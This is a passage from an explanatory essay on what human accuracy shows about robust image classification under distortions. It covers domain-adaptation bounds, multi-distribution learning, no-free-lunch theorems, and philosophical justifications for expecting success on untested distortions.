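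Xu and colleagues also found that people's accuracy varied less across distortion types than the models' did. In *LAION-C*, the average person's accuracy similarly varied less across the six distortions, from 29.1% to 71.0%, compared with 40.6% to 93.6% for EVA02-L. But the model was more accurate even on Stickers, where both scored lowest.

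## What does human accuracy show about what is possible?

Machines now beat people on many distortions, but the argument in Geirhos and colleagues' footnote doesn't depend on who is ahead. It only needs people to be accurate, and it has three steps:

1. On each distortion i, people reach some accuracy aᵢ.
2. A person has one visual system, which handles all the distortions.
3. So some single classifier reaches a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on together.

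The third step follows if all the accuracies come from the same person and a person counts as a classifier. The experiments don't quite meet either condition.

### Whose accuracy is it?

The published accuracies are averages over small groups, and the groups changed between experiments. Suppose Anna correctly identifies 90% of noisy images and 50% of blurred ones, while Ben identifies 50% of the noisy images and 90% of the blurred ones. Their average is 70% on each distortion, although neither reaches 70% on both.

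The results of the co-author who took part in nine of the twelve experiments are closer to the evidence needed for the argument. Geirhos and colleagues plot the full range of individual results next to each average, so one person must have reached at least the lowest plotted accuracy in all nine experiments.

Even if nobody had taken part in two experiments, we could pool results from different people to answer the question of whether some accurate classifier exists, though only that question. Suppose Anna is 90% accurate on noisy photographs and Ben is 90% accurate on blurred ones. Noisy and blurred photographs hardly overlap, so a classifier could give Anna's answer for every noisy image and Ben's for every blurred one, and be 90% accurate on both.

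Unlike a fixed rule, a person can also change how they classify images over time. Each experiment used one kind of distortion and took place on a separate day. Severities came in random order, but participants never had to switch between kinds of distortion from one image to the next, so they may have adjusted to noise on one day and to blur on another. A fixed rule could achieve the same effect by first identifying the distortion, which is easy for blur and noise.

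A person may also give different answers to the same image at different times. We can turn the person into a classifier by assigning each image the answer they would give most often. This classifier is wrong about an image only if the person gives the right answer to it at most half the time, so its error is at most twice the person's. *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) uses the same bound for majority votes among classifiers. If a person is right 80% of the time, the classifier is right at least 60% of the time. It would usually do better than the person, because occasional slips wouldn't change the most frequent answer.

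### Which images and labels do the accuracies cover?

Each human accuracy was measured at one severity of one distortion, so the experiments support a weaker claim about what is possible under strong noise than under mild noise.

The labels were also broad. A classifier that can tell a dog from a truck in a noisy photograph may be unable to tell a German shepherd from another breed. Guessing also helps slightly when there are only 16 choices. Someone who recognised 42% of the images and guessed the rest would score about 46%, whereas with 1,000 labels guessing would add almost nothing.

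Geirhos and colleagues left out unusually bright or dark photographs, about 5% of those otherwise suitable, because people's eyes adapt to the average brightness of the screen. The results therefore don't cover distorted versions of such photographs.

Finally, "many distortions at once" could mean that a person recognises the same photograph under every distortion. The results don't show this, because nobody saw an image twice within an experiment. A person who is right about 80% of images under each of two distortions recognises both versions of between 60% and 80% of photographs. With five distortions at the same accuracy, the person might not recognise any photograph in all five versions. The results also don't show that people can resist an adversary, and Dai and Gifford's bound limits how well they can.

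### Existence, representation and learnability

When someone calls a robust classifier "possible in principle", they may mean any of these:

- **Existence:** some rule reaches the stated accuracies, however large or complicated it is.
- **Representation:** a given type of network can implement such a rule if its internal settings are right.
- **Learnability:** a learning algorithm can find those settings from data that someone could actually collect.

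Human accuracy shows that a classifier with that accuracy exists for the tested conditions. That alone is a weak result, because a table that lists a label for every possible image is also a classifier. For grey images of 224 by 224 pixels with 256 brightness levels, the number of rows in that table has about 121,000 digits. More usefully, people's success shows that the distorted images still contain enough information to identify many of the objects, and that a brain can extract it within about two seconds.

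Human accuracy doesn't show that a particular network can do the same. A classifier with a single texture threshold can't label both clear and noisy photographs correctly, even if every person can. The best evidence about a type of network is a network of that type that succeeds. The ResNet-50 networks that learned to classify eight kinds of image showed two things that human accuracy couldn't have shown: that a ResNet-50 can represent a solution for all eight, and that it can learn one from the training images those networks had.

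### What carries over from clear images to noisy ones?

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that separates what human accuracy can tell us from what it can't. Suppose that an algorithm learns from a source distribution, such as clear photographs, and then has to label images from a target distribution, such as noisy ones. Let H be the set of classifiers that the algorithm could return. For every classifier h in H,

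target error of h ≤ source error of h + distance + λ

The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error of any single classifier in H:

λ = the smallest value of (source error + target error) over all classifiers in H

The distance depends on how often pairs of classifiers disagree:

distance = the largest value of |P(h and h′ disagree on a source image) − P(h and h′ disagree on a target image)| over all pairs h, h′ in H

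Ben-David and colleagues write this as half the HΔH-divergence, which is large if two classifiers nearly always agree on clear photographs but often disagree on noisy ones. Clear training photographs then give little indication of which classifier to use on noisy ones.

For example, suppose H contains only two rules for telling dogs from trucks, one based on outlines and one on textures.

| | Clear photographs | Noisy photographs |
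|---|---|---|
| Error of the outline rule | 4% | 10% |
| Error of the texture rule | 2% | 50% |
| Images on which the rules disagree | 5% | 50% |

The outline rule has a joint error of 4% + 10% = 14%, and the texture rule has 2% + 50% = 52%, so λ is 14%. The distance is 50% − 5% = 45%. An algorithm that minimises errors on clear photographs returns the texture rule. The bound limits this rule's error on noisy photographs to 2% + 45% + 14% = 61%, and its actual error is 50%. The outline rule works well on both kinds of image, but the algorithm doesn't return it because its error on clear photographs is 4%, compared with 2% for the texture rule.

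For the outline rule, the bound is 63%, but the actual error is only 10%. A large distance therefore means that success on clear images doesn't guarantee success on noisy ones, but it doesn't prove that a classifier will fail.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier with the lowest joint error. If h is wrong about a noisy image, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on noisy images. By the definition of distance, that rate is at most the rate at which they disagree on clear images plus the distance. They can disagree on a clear image only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate on clear images is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound. Ben-David and colleagues state it for two labels, but the same steps work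 for 16 labels.

Human error rates can give an upper bound on λ if H contains a rule about as accurate as people are. People had an error of 19.5% on images without noise and 24.9% at a noise width of 0.1, so λ would be at most the sum of the two, 44.4%. This bound is weak, because even if the distance and the source error were zero, it would guarantee only 55.6% accuracy on the noisy images.

A trained network can give a much tighter limit. After further training on the LAION-C distortions, ViT-H had an error of 0.8% on clear photographs and 6.4% on Vertical Lines. λ is therefore at most about 7.2% for networks of that type on these two kinds of images.

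Human accuracy does not limit the distance, because it involves only one rule, while the distance depends on every pair of rules the algorithm might return. Ben-David and colleagues estimate a distance of this kind by training a classifier to tell source images from target images. Suppose H contains a noise detector that is wrong about 1% of clear photographs and 1% of noisy ones, and a classifier that always answers "clear". These two disagree on 1% of clear photographs and 99% of noisy ones, so the distance is at least 98% and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

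Adding classifiers to H never raises λ and never lowers the distance. A flexible network may therefore be able to represent an excellent rule for both kinds of images, with no guarantee that training on clear photographs will find it. If H contains every possible classifier and each image has one correct label under each distribution, λ equals the minimum total error given by the conflict bound.

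Training on some noisy images reduces the problem. Suppose the algorithm minimises a weighted error, with weight α on noisy images and 1 − α on clear ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for any classifier in H, this weighted error differs from the error on noisy images by at most

(1 − α) × (distance + λ)

In the example with two rules, distance + λ is 59%. With a weight of 0.9 on noisy images, the difference is at most 5.9 percentage points. The texture rule's weighted error is then 45.2% and the outline rule's is 9.4%, so the algorithm would choose the outline rule.

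### How many examples do several distributions require?

If training can include every distortion, the remaining question is how many examples it takes. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao consider k distributions and a finite list of candidate classifiers. They measure a classifier by its error on whichever distribution is worst for it. The aim is to come within ε of the lowest such error that any candidate achieves. Up to a constant factor, their algorithm succeeds with probability 1 − δ if it has this many examples:

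(ln(number of candidates) + k × ln(k/δ)) / ε²

Suppose the logarithm of the number of candidates is 1,000, there are 12 distributions, and ε and δ are both 0.05. Ignoring constant factors, learning one distribution takes about 400,000 examples, and learning 12 separately takes about 4.8 million. Learning all 12 together takes about 426,000, because most of what the algorithm learns from one distribution helps it rule out candidates for the others.

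The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate and for each distribution. It lowers the weights of candidates that make mistakes and raises the weights of distributions where mistakes are common, then draws more examples from those distributions. If blurred images caused most of the errors, it would draw more blurred images.

The result is a random choice among candidates. A majority vote of the candidates gives a single fixed classifier, but with a weaker guarantee of twice the lowest worst-case error plus ε. The doubling hardly matters if some candidate is nearly perfect on every distribution.

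Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, extended the result to infinite sets of classifiers. They measure the size of a set by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its classifiers can label in every possible way. An algorithm that may return a random mixture of classifiers needs about (d + k)/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. An algorithm that must return a single classifier from the set needs about dk/ε² in the worst case, which is nearly 12 times as many when d = 1,000 and k = 12. A good single classifier can therefore exist but take many more examples to find than a good random mixture.

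The saving also requires control over the data. If some classifier makes no errors, an algorithm that can choose which distribution to sample next needs about (d + k)/ε examples. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, note that an algorithm without this choice needs at least on the order of dk/ε. With r rounds of choices, it needs about d/ε multiplied by a power of k whose exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/r, so a few rounds achieve much of the saving. Sampling on demand is easy for artificial distortions, since a computer can blur another labelled photograph whenever the algorithm needs one, but photographs taken in real fog are harder to obtain this way.

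Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao also tried a version of their method on ordinary data sets, where it could only choose which existing examples to reuse. On the image collection Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% after ordinary training and 86.4% with their method. But on a collection of sentences, with training stopped early, accuracy on the worst group was 66.0% after ordinary training and 43.1% with their method.

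Errors in the training labels make learning several distributions more expensive, even if the same classifier is best for all of them. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that with a label error rate of one quarter, the number of examples must be at least of the order of

d/ε + k × (the smaller of 1/ε² and d/ε)

The second part is the number of examples needed to check whether a classifier is good enough on each distribution. With perfect labels, the best classifier makes no mistakes, so a few hundred examples are typically enough to show that a classifier with 1% error is worse. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the best classifier disagrees with 25% of all labels and the one with 1% error disagrees with 25.5%. Telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of examples, and the algorithm has to do this separately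 for each distribution.

### Can data from other tasks fail to help?

*A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) considers an algorithm that learns from many data sets, each from a different task, and is judged on one target task. It proves that no algorithm working only from the data can guarantee that more data sets will improve its performance on the target, even when the same classifier is best for every task. An algorithm that is also given the tasks' ranking by relevance can come as close as desired to the best classifier with enough data sets. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one doesn't average over all labellings.

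A simplified version of their construction shows the difficulty. Suppose the only question is whether a certain grey shape is a dog or a truck, and each data set contains ten labels for it. In 20 data sets, all the labels are right. In a million others, each label is almost a coin toss, very slightly more likely to be right than wrong. By chance, about 977 of the million contain ten "dog" labels and about as many contain ten "truck" labels. The 20 reliable data sets add 20 to the count for the right answer, but chance alone typically makes the two counts differ by about 44. Someone who knew which data sets were reliable could answer the question from a single label in one of them.

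The theorem applies only to very small data sets. Its noise parameter, β, runs from 0, where labels can be extremely noisy, to 1, where noise is low. The number of examples in each data set must be less than 2/β − 1, so if β is one half, a data set can have at most two examples.

*When More Data Doesn't Help* (Hanneke and Xu, 2026) removed that limit by constructing tasks for which knowing the relevant data sets still gives an advantage that no algorithm can match from the data alone, however many examples each data set contains. But if β is one half and each data set has n examples, the construction needs at least nⁿ data sets, which is 10 billion for ten examples each and a number with 3,001 digits for 1,000 examples each. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could succeed when there are fewer data sets.

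A dozen distortions with thousands of photographs each are far outside this range. The labels are also mostly reliable, because each distorted photograph inherits the label of the original. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that when noise is low, pooling all the data is close to the best any algorithm can do. Their theorem therefore gives little reason to expect training on many distortions to fail.

Even the best use of other tasks may not be good enough, though. To measure how well one task prepares a learner for another, Hanneke and Kpotufe use a number ρ, called the transfer exponent:

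extra error on the target ≤ C × (extra error on the source)^(1/ρ)

Suppose a classifier has an extra error of 1% on the source, meaning its error is 1 percentage point above that of the best classifier. Ignoring the constant C, its extra error on the target is at most 1% if ρ is 1 and at most 10% if ρ is 2. If ρ is infinite, there is no useful limit. People's accuracy shows that one classifier can do well on both tasks, but it doesn't determine ρ, which depends on how all the other available classifiers behave.

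The transfer exponent can also depend on the direction of transfer. Training on noisy photographs might help a classifier label clear ones, even if training on clear photographs helps little with noisy ones. The best way to combine data sets can therefore depend on which task is the target, even when the same classifier is best for every task.

### Does it matter how people became accurate?

Human accuracy shows that a rule that works well across many input distributions exists, however long it took to find. Evolution shaped the human visual system over hundreds of millions of years, and each person then trains it further through years of seeing. That may make it unfair to compare people with a network trained on a million photographs, but it doesn't change how accurate people are.

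The objection matters more for learnability. Human accuracy is evidence that some process can find a robust rule, but nobody knows how much data that process used. Huber and colleagues' estimate of 11 to 85 million images for a five-year-old leaves out what evolution contributed. An algorithm without that contribution might need far more examples or never find such a rule.

Ben-David and colleagues' bound suggests one way evolution could have helped. In the example with two rules, suppose evolution had removed the texture rule, leaving only the outline rule in H. The distance would fall from 45% to zero, since there would be no second rule to disagree with, and λ would stay at 14%. The bound on the outline rule's error with noisy photographs would then be 4% + 0% + 14% = 18% instead of 63%. An inductive bias that excludes the wrong rules can thus partly substitute for training examples. Engineers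 could try to build in a similar bias, but they can't tell from people's accuracy alone which one to use.

Another objection is that brains work differently from artificial networks. Brains have many feedback connections, and Geirhos and colleagues point to evidence that vision also relies on "local gain control", in which cells adjust their responses to the activity around them. A network without such mechanisms might be unable to represent the human rule, or need to be much larger to do so.

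This objection doesn't rule out the existence of such a classifier either, because a classifier is defined by its answers, not by how it reaches them. The objection is also less persuasive now that networks have done so well. Geirhos and colleagues concluded from their specialist networks that the brain's more complicated structure didn't seem necessary for handling even strong distortions of this kind. Networks also make different mistakes from people, which suggests there is more than one way to be accurate.

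### A floor for accuracy, not a ceiling

The best possible classifier must be at least as accurate as people, but it could be much more accurate. In Crowder and Malik's small study, for example, people recognised none of the "colour flatten" images, which networks could learn to classify. Low human accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a distortion has made recognition impossible.

Network accuracy also gives a lower bound on what is achievable, and Geirhos and colleagues describe their specialist's accuracy on uniform noise, which was above 70%, in this way. After further training, ViT-H was more accurate than the best person on all six LAION-C distortions, with a single set of weights. For those six, human accuracy is therefore no longer needed to show that one classifier can handle many distortions.

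## What justifies expecting success on a distortion nobody has tested?

A classifier's success on past distortions doesn't logically imply success on the next one, however many it has handled. Suppose a classifier either passes or fails on each of 13 distortions, where a pass means at least 70% accuracy. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible records. After twelve passes, only two remain possible, one ending in a pass and one in a failure. If all the records were equally probable at the start, the chance of a thirteenth pass is still one half. Schurz (2020) generalizes this in *Meta-Induction*, where a uniform distribution over sequences of yes-or-no events gives the next "yes" a probability of one half, whatever share of the earlier events were "yes".

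Expecting success on an untested distortion raises the problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century. Schurz (2023) describes induction as projecting observed patterns from the past to the future. Hume asked what justifies doing this, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald divide his argument into two parts. Logic alone can't justify induction, because a pattern could stop without contradiction. Experience can't justify it either. As Sterkenburg explains in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, appealing to induction's past success is circular, since it uses induction to predict that induction will keep working.

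### Past problems and the next one

Perhaps a learner that has seen many problems can work out what new ones will be like. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch theorem also applies to learning of this kind. Suppose there are N problems, each with n inputs and k labels, and the learner has seen the complete correct labelling of the first m. Then

number of ways the remaining problems can turn out = k^((N−m)n)

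Each possible labelling of the next problem is correct in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these cases. The proof gives every labelling a number and treats predicting the next number as an ordinary learning problem, where the input is a problem's place in the list and the label is the number of its labelling. The claim then follows from the basic counting result.

For example, suppose each problem is a distortion of the same two photographs, one of a dog and one of a truck, and the only labels are "dog" and "truck". Both images kept their labels under the first two of four distortions, blur and noise. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of correct labels for the two images under the other two distortions. Each of the four possible labellings is correct for the third distortion in four of these cases. A learner that expects the labels to stay the same on the third distortion gets both images right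 in 4 cases, one right in 8 and none right in 4, so its average accuracy over the 16 cases is one half. A learner that expects the labels to swap has the same average, and both averages would still be one half if twelve distortions had come before instead of two.

Label inheritance, the fact that a distorted dog is still a dog, helps a learner only if the learner knows something about how the new distortion changes a picture. Let P and Q be two patterns of pixels unlike anything in the training images. One possible distortion turns a dog photograph into P and a truck photograph into Q, and another turns the dog into Q and the truck into P. Both preserve the labels, yet P shows a dog under one distortion and a truck under the other. So anyone who expects success on a new distortion must assume something about which distortions are likely, such as that outlines stay roughly in place.

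Natural selection alone doesn't justify expecting success on new inputs. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule that turns any of 19 inputs into one of 19 outputs. Every day the creatures all receive the same input, and only those that give the right output survive. After three different inputs, all the survivors are right about those three. But if every possible rule was equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 gets a new input right on the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection helps with new inputs only if some rules were more common than others from the start. Ebtekar and colleagues think this was true of real evolution, because molecules form simple computing machines more readily than complicated ones.

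### Choosing the classifier that tested worst

Wolpert uses cross-validation to show how much such an assumption matters in ordinary research. He imagines two scientists who choose from the same list of learning algorithms, one by cross-validation and the other by anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that does worst on held-out examples. Because the list is fixed, each scientist's procedure is itself a learning algorithm, a rule that turns training data into a classifier, so the theorem applies to it.

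Suppose that, on all twelve distortions tested, a network that relies on outlines was more accurate than one that relies on textures. On a thirteenth distortion, the two networks are still equally accurate when averaged over every possible labelling of the new images.

Wolpert tells a similar story about two professors who design search algorithms. Professor Smith's algorithms have usually beaten Professor Jones's. One forecaster expects Smith to keep winning, and another expects Jones to start winning. Loosely speaking, each forecaster outperforms the other in the same number of possible worlds, even if Jones always submits an algorithm that searches at random.

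Wolpert argues that trust in held-out tests rests on an assumption about which problems are likely, and that nobody has written this assumption down. He doesn't recommend choosing the worst performer. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would, and he concedes that it is difficult to construct problems on which this choice wins. Researchers often argue about other assumptions, such as a preference for smooth functions, but not about this one, although every contest with a hidden test set depends on it.

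If a classifier does well on 1,000 blurred photographs, we can expect it to do well on more photographs with the same blur, provided they come from the same distribution. Expecting it to do well on a new distortion requires another assumption, which testing a million more blurred photographs wouldn't justify.

### Justifying an algorithm relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald respond by setting a weaker standard for justifying a learning algorithm. The theorem covers algorithms whose only input is data, but many standard methods also need a model, which is often a set of candidate classifiers that the user chooses. The model expresses the user's assumptions about the problem, and the algorithm is justified if it does about as well as those assumptions allow.

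Cross-validation meets this standard. In a simple version, a researcher trains m candidate algorithms on half of n labelled examples and keeps the one whose classifier makes the fewest errors on the other half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that

expected error of the chosen classifier ≤ expected error of the best candidate + √(ln m / n)

With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, the last term is about 2.1 percentage points. Choosing the worst performer instead gives an error similarly close to the worst candidate's. If the candidates' expected errors range from 10% to 60%, cross-validation has an expected error of about 12% or less, and the opposite method about 58% or more. Sterkenburg and Grünwald can't imagine any condition that would give the opposite method an interesting guarantee of its own.

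The proof assumes that all examples, including future ones, are independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, notes that this is already a kind of "uniformity of nature" assumption, which Hume thought induction relied on. A new distortion changes the distribution, and Sterkenburg warns that such changes, which may occur once a classifier is in use, threaten the robustness of what it has learned.

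The assumption can still be useful if the distortions are drawn at random. Suppose someone picks twelve distortions at random from a large population, and a classifier passes on all of them. If it would pass on no more than 78% of the population, the chance of twelve passes would be about 5% or less, so we could be fairly confident that it would pass on most other distortions from that population. This reasoning doesn't cover distortions from outside the population, where the classifier could still fail. In practice, though, researchers choose distortions because they are common, easy to program or interesting. When Mintun and colleagues tested classifiers on distortions chosen to be unlike the usual ones, much of the benefit of special training disappeared.

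Another option is to assume something about the classifier, for example that it can ignore fine detail. That would justify expecting success on a new distortion that changes only fine detail, as many kinds of blur do. The same classifier could still fail on fog, which disturbs the broad patches of light and shade it must then rely on.

An earlier paper also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) describes a drawback of strong assumptions. A simpler set of candidate classifiers comes with a better guarantee, but the guarantee only covers how close the chosen classifier comes to the best one in the set. If no candidate works in fog, the algorithm may find the best of them and still fail.

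The main objection to this answer is that the model needs a justification too. Hume thought that all induction relied on a single principle, the uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald take up the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply that every induction needs some assumption, but different inductions can rely on different ones. Yet the evidence for each of these assumptions relies on further assumptions, and so on without end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that they haven't solved this problem.

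Local assumptions about distortions still have a practical advantage, because an engineer can sometimes check them. If a program can apply the new distortion to a few photographs, the engineer can compare the images before and after, without any labels, to see whether it changes mainly fine detail. No comparable check exists for the claim that nature is uniform.

### Are real problems simple?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) propose a much more general assumption. They argue that real data tend to be simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns, so one network can do well on many different problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program, in a given programming language, that outputs the data.

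For example, 1,000 photographs with twelve distorted versions each give 12,000 distorted images. With 16 possible labels, each label takes 4 bits, so listing the labels of all the distorted images takes 48,000 bits. If the images are in order and each keeps the label of its original photograph, a program can store 1,000 labels in 4,000 bits and repeat each one twelve times. Random labels almost never allow such a saving, because at most a fraction 2^(1−k) of all strings of a given length can be shortened by k bits or more. For k = 20, that is about two in a million. A uniform average over labellings therefore gives nearly all its weight to labellings with no pattern to learn.

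An accurate classifier is a way to compress labels, because someone who has the images and the classifier needs to store only corrections. For a million images with two equally common labels, storing the labels directly takes a million bits. With a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the corrections take about 286,000 bits, plus the length of the classifier's program. Goldblum and colleagues use this connection to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If the labels are random and the data set is large enough, almost certainly no classifier of limited size can do much better than guessing, even on the data it was trained on.

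They then used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets, including CIFAR-10 and several tables of data. The labels shrank enough to rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence.

Researchers tested whether a network's bias is useful outside the field it was designed for by turning tables into pictures. Each column of a table, such as one about airline delays or clicks on adverts, became one pixel, and a small image-recognition network had to predict the label. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were no help, but it still performed well. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on its error by adding a penalty for the trained network's compressed size to its error on the training data. This limit was close to the actual error on new examples, so simplicity seems to account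 for most of the network's success.

Language models also favoured simple sequences. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i, and measured the probability that GPT-3 models assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and the largest model favoured simple sequences more strongly than much smaller models did. Even untrained GPT-2 models produced repetitive ten-symbol sequences far more often than irregular ones, so their bias must come from the network's design and its random starting values.

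These experiments are good evidence that one network can suit very different problems, but they didn't include new distortions. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between being unable to learn a problem and being tested on examples from a different distribution. Their bounds assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

A preference for simplicity can also select the wrong rule. The earlier classifier that measures only fine texture can separate clear dogs from clear trucks with one threshold, but it needs three to label both clear and noisy photographs correctly. A learner that favours simple rules and has seen only clear photographs will choose one threshold and mislabel noisy photographs. A preference for simplicity justifies expecting success on a new distortion only if the simplest rule that fits the training images relies on something the distortion leaves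 intact. Varied training images make this more likely, because they eliminate simple rules that rely on fragile features.

Even a simple distortion can cause trouble. The "colour flatten" change that defeated Crowder and Malik takes only a few lines of code.

### Simple in which language?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. In one language, "labels stay the same under every distortion" may be the shortest rule that fits twelve tested distortions. Another language could have a one-letter command for "labels stay the same under the first twelve distortions and then swap", which would make that rule the simpler one, although both fit the twelve equally well.

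Ebtekar and colleagues point out that one can present any set of probabilities as a preference for simplicity by giving probable outcomes short codes and improbable ones long codes. An outcome with a probability of 1/8, for example, gets a three-bit code. Complexities measured in two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. That difference hardly matters for very large data sets, but it can outweigh the evidence from only twelve distortions.

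They also question the appeal to real data. If simplicity is a good guide because it has worked on past data sets, the argument generalises from past problems to the next one, and their theorem about past problems applies to it. Wolpert argues on similar grounds that proofs based on program length don't refute the no-free-lunch theorem. These proofs assume a prior that favours short programs and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem.

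Sterkenburg's 2026 paper avoids the dependence on language by measuring the simplicity of a whole set of classifiers instead of a single one. It uses the VC dimension, which stays the same however the classifiers are described. This measure can differ from everyday ideas of simplicity. For example, the set of all sine waves has only one adjustable number but an infinite VC dimension, because for any number of suitably chosen points, each possible labelling has a wave that fits it.

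The size of a set of rules doesn't show whether it contains a good classifier. In an example with 19 inputs, Ebtekar and colleagues construct two sets of 361 rules each. One contains the rule "the label of x is x", and the other contains the complicated remainder rule that fits the same examples. Because the sets are the same size, size gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Short programs, given what is already available

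Ebtekar and colleagues' own answer starts from Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It covers every program that could produce the data. In a simplified version, each program's starting weight halves with every extra bit of length, and the method discards any program whose output contradicts the data.

Suppose only two programs fit the first twelve distortions. "Labels always stay the same" is 10 bits long, and "labels stay the same twelve times and then swap" is 20 bits long. The short program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the long one, so by this method the odds are 1,024 to 1 that labels stay the same under the thirteenth distortion.

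Solomonoff induction comes with a guarantee about total loss. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so the loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and one bit for a 50/50 guess. Up to a constant, the method's total loss exceeds that of any rival program by at most the rival's length in bits, however long the data and even if an adversary chooses them. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the next prediction will be right. If the labels swapped under the thirteenth distortion, the method would lose about 10 bits on that one prediction, which is well within the guarantee.

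Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the choice of language by measuring length relative to an "information vantage point", which is everything the learner can already look up. *Hamlet* is a long text, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to identify it for someone who has a copy. Similarly, a program can be short because it calls on existing software, stored data or trained networks. If a more suitable programming language is available to the learner, using it adds only a short reference to the program's length. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a rival can do substantially better than this version of Solomonoff induction only if its code contains extra information about the data. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create much such information.

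On this view, success on a new distortion is reasonable to expect if the learner can briefly describe how to handle it in terms of what it already has. A mixture of familiar blur and noise would qualify if the learner has access to image-editing software and a good classifier. A distortion that rearranges the 50,000 pixels of every photograph in the same secret, randomly chosen order would not qualify. Anyone who knows the order can restore the pictures exactly, but writing it down takes about 708,000 bits. With 16 labels, a random guess incurs a loss of 4 bits. Ignoring constants, the guarantee would still hold even if the learner did no better than guess on the first 177,000 labelled images while a rival who knew the order made no mistakes.

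Another, practical objection is that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever produce more output. Practical methods can only approximate it. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge this, and they describe the evidence that modern networks do approximate it as preliminary.

If we consider only methods that computers can run, every method again has a better rival. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's version of this result, that there is no "cleverest learning machine". Putnam's argument doesn't average over possible worlds, so it still applies if we reject the uniform distribution over them.

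### Following the method with the best record

Gerhard Schurz defends relying on past success without assuming that the world is simple. His "meta-induction" applies induction to prediction methods rather than to events. A meta-inductivist tracks the record of every available method and bases new predictions on those that have done best. In an abstract quoted in the forum post *A Meta-Inductive Approach to Hume's Problem of Induction*, Schurz states that some such strategies are approximately optimal among all accessible methods "in arbitrary possible worlds". If methods that extend past patterns have the best record so far, the meta-inductivist has a reason to use them without assuming that nature is uniform.

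The formula that Ebtekar and colleagues use to combine predictors guarantees a limit on how far the combination's total loss can exceed that of the best predictor. For eight predictors that start with equal weight, the limit is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Over 100 distortions, that averages at most 0.03 bits per distortion.

Wolpert objected that meta-induction favours a prior that is friendly to induction. In *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, Schurz replies that his method isn't tied to any particular prior. His claim can be true in every possible world because it only compares meta-induction with the other available methods. If all of those methods fail on the next distortion, meta-induction fails too.

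The comparison is also less reassuring for a single untested distortion than for a long series, because all three bits of extra loss could fall on the thirteenth distortion. If the best method then gave the correct answer a probability of 1, the combination would have given it only 1/8.

Meta-induction also needs feedback. If a system has several classifiers and receives the correct labels as it runs, it can give more weight to its outline network when that network is more accurate than its texture network on a new kind of fog. A fixed classifier can't adjust this way, and neither can a system that never receives the correct labels, because it has no record of which network did better. Meta-induction therefore helps only after someone has labeled images with the new distortion, when the distortion is no longer untested.
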